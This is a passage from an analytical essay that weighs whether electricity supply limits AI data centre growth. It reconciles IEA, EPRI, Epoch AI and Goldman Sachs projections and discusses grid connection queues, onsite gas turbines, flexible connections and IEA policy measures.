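Maryam Cope goes further in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. Cope argues that power supply, "not silicon, now sets the upper bound" on how quickly companies can deploy new computing. Cope uses "Watt's Law" to mean that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, from chips to software.

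Cope's evidence does not establish the stronger claim. Cope cites Aurora, a US government supercomputer that draws about 39 MW, which shows that large computers need a lot of electricity. Cope also cites a statement by ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, that energy use "could" limit training if the industry does not deal with cost and power. Neither compares the supply of power with the supply of chips. To show that power is the limiting factor, Cope would need evidence that developers have large numbers of working chips they cannot power.

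### Epoch's figures against the IEA's

Epoch usually gives the capacity of data centres rather than their yearly electricity use. The first step in comparing the two is to turn the Base Case's 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2030 into an average draw:

465 TWh ÷ 8.76 = an average draw of about 53 GW.

The EPRI study has about 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide in that year. It assumes that AI data centres use 70% of their capacity on average, so an average draw of 53 GW would require:

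53 GW ÷ 0.70 = about 76 GW of capacity.

The conversion therefore accounts for 23 GW of the 47 GW gap, about half. At an 80% load, it would account for 13 GW.

The other 24 GW understates how much the two growth assumptions differ. The EPRI study starts from 10 GW and assumes tenfold growth in five years, or 58% a year. The IEA's figure starts from 155 TWh in 2025, which corresponds to about 25 GW of capacity, and triples by 2030, growing by about 25% a year. Starting from 10 GW, the IEA's growth rate would have led to only 30 GW in 2030. The difference in growth therefore accounts for 70 GW, and the IEA's higher starting point offsets 46 GW of it. The starting points differ partly because the EPRI study used data from 2024 and early 2025, when there were far fewer AI servers.

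Newer data support the higher starting point. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 30 GW of AI data centre capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Capacity would then need to grow by only 27% a year, almost the IEA's rate, to reach 100 GW at the end of 2030. The EPRI study's total for 2030 now looks compatible with the Base Case, even though the study's growth rate does not.

Epoch's later figure of 100 GW for the United States alone is much harder to reconcile with the IEA's. If the United States has half the world's AI capacity, the world total would be 200 GW. At a 70% load, AI data centres would then use about 1,230 TWh a year, more than the Base Case projects for all data centres and nearly as much as the Lift-Off Case. If the US share were 75%, they would still use about 820 TWh.

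Epoch's and the IEA's figures for chip sales differ similarly. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the IEA's Base Case, annual shipments of accelerators grow 2.2-fold over five years, or about 17% a year. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Epoch measures computing power rather than the number of chips, and newer chips are faster. If chips get 44% faster each year, as Epoch assumed in 2024, 2.5-fold growth in computing power means about 74% more chips a year. The chips' electricity use grows faster than their number because newer chips draw more power. Nvidia rates its B200 at 1,000 W and the older H100 at 700 W.

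Even after this adjustment, chip sales have recently grown several times as fast as the IEA expects for the rest of the decade. Epoch measures the recent past and the IEA projects to 2030, so both figures can be right, but only if growth slows sharply. Growth has slowed before, from about sixfold in 2023, and the memory shortage is a reason to expect it to slow further through 2027.

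## Evidence from grids and building sites, and the IEA's policy advice

Growth in the largest data centres has not slowed so far, which suggests that a shortage of electricity is not yet holding AI back everywhere. In September 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power (the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads). By November the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

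Stargate, the data centre programme led by OpenAI and SoftBank, is expanding quickly too. Its campus in Abilene, Texas, had 0.3 GW running in April 2026, when six other US sites were under construction. Abilene had about 0.82 GW running in November. Epoch AI projects that the whole programme will exceed 9 GW by 2029.

Computing capacity at the largest site has grown even faster than electrical power. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every ten months for IT power. Computing capacity therefore grows 3.3-fold a year and IT power 2.3-fold, so each watt supports about 43% more computing every year. New Carlisle draws more power than Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranked Colossus 2 first for computing capacity in November.

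The IEA's satellite tracking shows a similar pace. The agency found that capacity at 21 US sites tripled in 18 months, which means it doubled about every 11 months, and reached more than 6 GW in total. Each site is designed for between 600 MW and 5 GW. But the agency estimates capacity from completed floor space, so it would count a finished hall that is still waiting for power. It also chose large sites where construction was under way, so their growth provides little evidence about projects that stalled.

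### What holds projects up

Developers can build a data centre in one to two years. Spencer and colleagues put the wait for transformers at two to three years and for gas turbines at about five. A grid connection can take five to ten years in many jurisdictions. They say that electricity has become a binding constraint on new data centres in some areas, and that the memory AI servers need is also a binding constraint. The two can both apply, since memory limits how many servers manufacturers can make and a slow grid limits where companies can run them.

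Some developers have kept growing by opening data centres before the grid could fully power them. When xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened one in Memphis in 2024, it could draw only 8 MW from the grid, according to *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress. The company installed 422 MW of gas turbines, then scaled them back after it got a 150 MW grid connection, with batteries as backup.

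Today's growth is also a poor guide to 2030. Sites due to open then will need connections and equipment that developers are already queuing for, so the long waits may not yet have had their full effect.

Local opposition can stop a project even where power is available. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 US projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed. At the IEA's cost estimate for advanced AI data centres, that is 2-2.5 GW. *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that developers cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 directly to local opposition. The two counts come from different organisations and may use different definitions, so they don't establish a trend. Developers may also revive some of the projects elsewhere.

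### What the Texas queue measures

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the state's main grid. In January 2026 its queue of large customers exceeded 230 GW, up from 130 GW in April 2025 and 2.7 times the grid's record demand of 85 GW.

Developers have good reasons to ask for more than they need. A request reserves a place in line, so a company that wants one site may apply for several, or apply before it has any customers. A longer queue gives developers reason to apply even earlier, which lengthens it further. According to Works in Progress, US applicants withdrew 72% of the connection requests they had submitted since 2000.

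Even completed data centres rarely use all the capacity they reserve. EPRI found that the large cloud companies' sites used an average of 75% of their connected capacity, and smaller sites shared by several tenants used 57%. About three-quarters of the Texas queue in December 2024 came from data centres. If that share still held, and developers went on to build 28% of the capacity and use it at a rate of 75%, the average demand would be:

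230 GW × 0.75 × 0.28 × 0.75 = about 36 GW.

This is only an illustration, because past withdrawal rates may not apply to AI companies. But it shows that a queue can be six times as large as actual demand and still include enough real projects to strain a grid. An extra 36 GW would be more than 40% of Texas's record electricity demand.

The queue does not measure a shortage either, because applicants are waiting for engineers to study their projects and for utilities to build any upgrades, which takes time even where power is plentiful. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. Power plants have their own queue in Texas, which includes 225 GW of wind and solar and 57 GW of gas. Batteries are the largest single technology in that queue. Many of these projects, like many of the data centres, may never be built.

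Prices are a better sign of what people with money at stake expect. In March 2026, forward prices for power in northern Texas, which buyers agree before delivery, were fairly flat through 2030. Traders evidently did not expect data centres to outrun supply for long, but this is weak evidence because few people trade contracts so far ahead. ERCOT forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. Any such forecast depends heavily on how much of the queue the forecaster expects developers to build.

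There can be a real shortage even when the queue is short. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019, and developers who could not apply would not have appeared in a queue. In the Canadian province of Alberta, data centres requested 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary limit of 1.2 GW. That limit is a better indication of how much the grid could safely take than the amount requested.

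### Whether the United States has enough electricity

The essay in Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot get it to them. Before connecting a new plant or a large customer, a grid operator simulates how the connection would affect power flows at peak demand. The applicant then learns what grid upgrades are needed and decides whether to go ahead. If it withdraws, the operator may have to repeat its studies of other projects that relied on the same upgrades. One repeated study raised the upgrade costs of a 242 MW wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project was already running.

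Operators generally handle requests in the order they arrive. Regulators chose this rule in the early 2000s, when grids had plenty of room and the main worry was that utilities would favour their own power plants. The median wait for a new power plant grew from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. The essay proposes letting developers bid for places in a faster queue, because they know better than any official how likely their project is to succeed.

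The best evidence for this argument comes from PJM, the largest US grid, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. Electricity suppliers there paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to secure future generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Many renewable projects had been waiting at least five years to connect. If PJM had connected 30% of them, the cost would have been 63% lower.

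But plants still waiting for a connection do not produce electricity, and in 2025 PJM could not buy enough capacity to meet the demand it projected. The United States may have enough electricity over the year, but the essay does not show that every grid has enough at peak hours. PJM's shortfall could be smaller than it looks, since its forecasts may count the same data centre more than once, and it has already lowered its near-term forecast for 2026. Faster studies would help connect more plants, but they would not shorten the wait for turbines or transformers.

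Jason Tofsky, who leads Goldman Sachs's investment banking for digital infrastructure, is gloomier. He said in the bank's October report that "power is probably the forever bottleneck". Mills reports that about 2,600 GW of US power plants and storage projects are waiting for grid connections, and that the median project takes about five years from application to operation. Because these projects would supply electricity, their wait is better evidence of a slow grid than of a lack of companies willing to build. It supports the diagnosis in Works in Progress more than Tofsky's view that the bottleneck is probably permanent.

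Goldman also expects global data centre power demand to grow by 170% between 2025 and 2030, compared with 96% in the IEA's Base Case. Goldman's growth rate would bring the IEA's 2025 total to about 1,310 TWh in 2030, slightly more than in the Lift-Off Case. So the bank expects power to delay a very large expansion but not prevent it.

Local opposition accounts for 88% of the cancelled and delayed projects in Goldman's count. Some of that opposition is about electricity bills, and developers waiting for a grid connection may not announce a delay, so the count could miss their projects. Still, it suggests that US projects have recently had at least as much trouble getting local permission as getting power.

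### Onsite gas

A data centre that generates its own power from gas needs spare turbines, because operators typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, while a gas turbine is available for only 85-95% of the year. Suppose a 1 GW data centre has ten 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten will be available only 60% of the time:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60.

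With 15 turbines, an overbuild of 50%, the site would fall short for about half an hour a year. That overbuild is in the middle of the 30-70% that Spencer and colleagues estimate. Extra turbines would not help if the gas pipeline failed, so the site may also need stored fuel or diesel generators.

The spare turbines make the electricity expensive. It costs roughly $180-220 per megawatt-hour if each turbine is available 85% of the time, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. Some AI companies will still pay this to open their data centers sooner. They also need batteries, because demand can rise faster than a turbine can start. At one AI training site, demand jumped from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, while a turbine derived from a jet engine takes about five minutes to reach full output after starting.

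Developers have not started building most of the planned plants. Spencer and colleagues used satellite images to follow 63 of them, with a total planned capacity of 50 GW. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the share of capacity where work had not started fell from nearly 90% to 75%. By February 2026, developers were preparing the ground for 10% of the capacity and had put up visible structures for 11%. The completed share stayed at about 5%.

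The IEA expects 15-27 GW of onsite gas capacity worldwide by 2030. After allowing for spare turbines, this would supply 9-20 GW of data centre demand. In the United States, where most of this capacity will be, onsite plants could cover 6-13% of the growth in data centre capacity. That could matter a great deal to a company trying to open one large site quickly, but the rest of the growth would still depend on the grid.

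Turbine supply makes a much higher figure unlikely. The leading manufacturers can make 50-60 GW a year for all their customers, and orders rose by 70% in 2025. The plans mostly rely on smaller turbines and engines, which can arrive sooner than large turbines, but Spencer and colleagues doubt that onsite gas will always be faster than waiting for a grid connection.

### The IEA's recommendations

In its April 2026 advice, the IEA proposed several measures for managing data centres, each suited to a different obstacle. The table's last column is an assessment of who would gain most.

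| Measure | Obstacle | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reform of connection queues and faster permits | Speculative requests and slow approvals | Speeds up serious AI projects |
| Non-firm connections, demand response and batteries | Peak-hour shortages and slow grid upgrades | Speeds up AI projects and limits costs for others |
| More disclosure and better forecasts | Uncertainty about how much power data centres will use | Protects others from paying for unused equipment |
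| Fair allocation of grid costs | Higher bills and the opposition they cause | Protects other customers |

The agency also wants energy companies to use more AI, which could help them carry more electricity on existing power lines, but the benefit to data centres would be smaller and less direct.

### Measures that would speed up AI

Grid operators can clear speculative projects from a queue by asking for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready to build. Some places now connect projects in the order they are ready, rather than the order they applied. Regulators can also take back capacity that a developer has reserved but does not use. These reforms cost little and would help the developers most likely to build. However, several US grid operators have already raised deposits and started studying projects in groups, and their backlogs have kept growing. Shortening a queue also does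 not add power lines, so these reforms will help most where the grid has room and paperwork is the main cause of delay.

A non-firm connection can save more time. The customer gets power before the utility finishes the upgrades, but must let the utility cut supply when the grid is under stress. ERCOT already offers this kind of connection to power plants by default, which helps explain why its queue moves faster than those of other US grids. A data centre with such a connection could run on batteries or generators during peak hours, or postpone some of its computing.

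Researchers at Duke University made the estimate that existing US grids could carry another 76 GW if the new customers were flexible. A full shutdown would achieve the required cut of 0.25% in annual use in:

0.0025 × 8,760 hours = about 22 hours.

If the data centres cut only half their load each time, they would need to do so for 44 hours. Works in Progress describes the condition as 22 hours of disconnection, in episodes of a few hours at most. A four-hour battery could then cover an episode without interrupting any computing. At $1,300 per kilowatt, batteries for a 1 GW site would cost $1.3 billion, about 3% of the data centre's cost.

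The 76 GW is an upper limit on what flexibility could achieve quickly. It is a total for most of the country, so it doesn't establish whether the lines near a particular site have room. Data centres would have to reliably cut their use of grid power during the same few hours, including on several days in a row during a heat wave, when batteries would need time to recharge. Supplying all 76 GW from batteries would take six to eight times the 10-12 GW of longer-lasting batteries that the IEA expects at US data centres by 2030. Flexible data centres would also still need transformers.

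Spencer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the world's grids. They find that current power systems have room for all the data centre capacity they project to 2035 if the data centres are flexible for 0.1-1% of the year, or about 9-88 hours. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that flexible connections and technology for getting more out of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 GW of the more than 2,500 GW waiting to connect worldwide. Much of that is renewable power and storage, so the figure does not show how many data centres could connect.

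Operators have reasons to resist. A company that rents out space in a data centre may not know which of its tenants' tasks can wait, and its contracts may penalise any interruption. Idle chips are expensive too. But a data centre that sat idle for 22 hours would lose only 0.25% of a year's computing, while one that waited a year for a firm connection would lose all of it. Most AI companies should therefore accept interruptions if that gets them connected sooner. The contracts, and the question of who controls the computing, look like harder problems than the lost output.

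### Measures that mainly protect other customers

Better forecasts would help utilities avoid building for data centres that are never built. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose more about when they expect to use their reserved capacity and to work more closely with grid operators. This could speed up AI a little, since a utility may invest sooner if it trusts a customer's plans. But if companies forecast demand more honestly, utilities could also build less. The main beneficiaries would be households that would otherwise share the cost of idle equipment.

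Rules on who pays for the grid have a similar purpose. From January 2027, Virginia will have a new class of electricity rates for customers above 25 MW that use power steadily. These customers will have to commit for a long period, pay a minimum charge even if they use less than planned, and pay a fee if they leave early. In Canada, the utility Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres above 5 MW about twice what large customers pay now.

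Such charges are unlikely to drive many AI companies away, because electricity is a small part of their costs. They would burden smaller operators more, as well as speculative developers, who might leave the queue and free up capacity. Charges could even speed up AI if they persuaded local people that data centres would not raise their bills. They would do less to persuade residents who object to a data centre's environmental effects. Several large technology companies have signed a pledge with the US government to limit their effect on other customers' bills, for example by paying for grid upgrades, but it is not binding.
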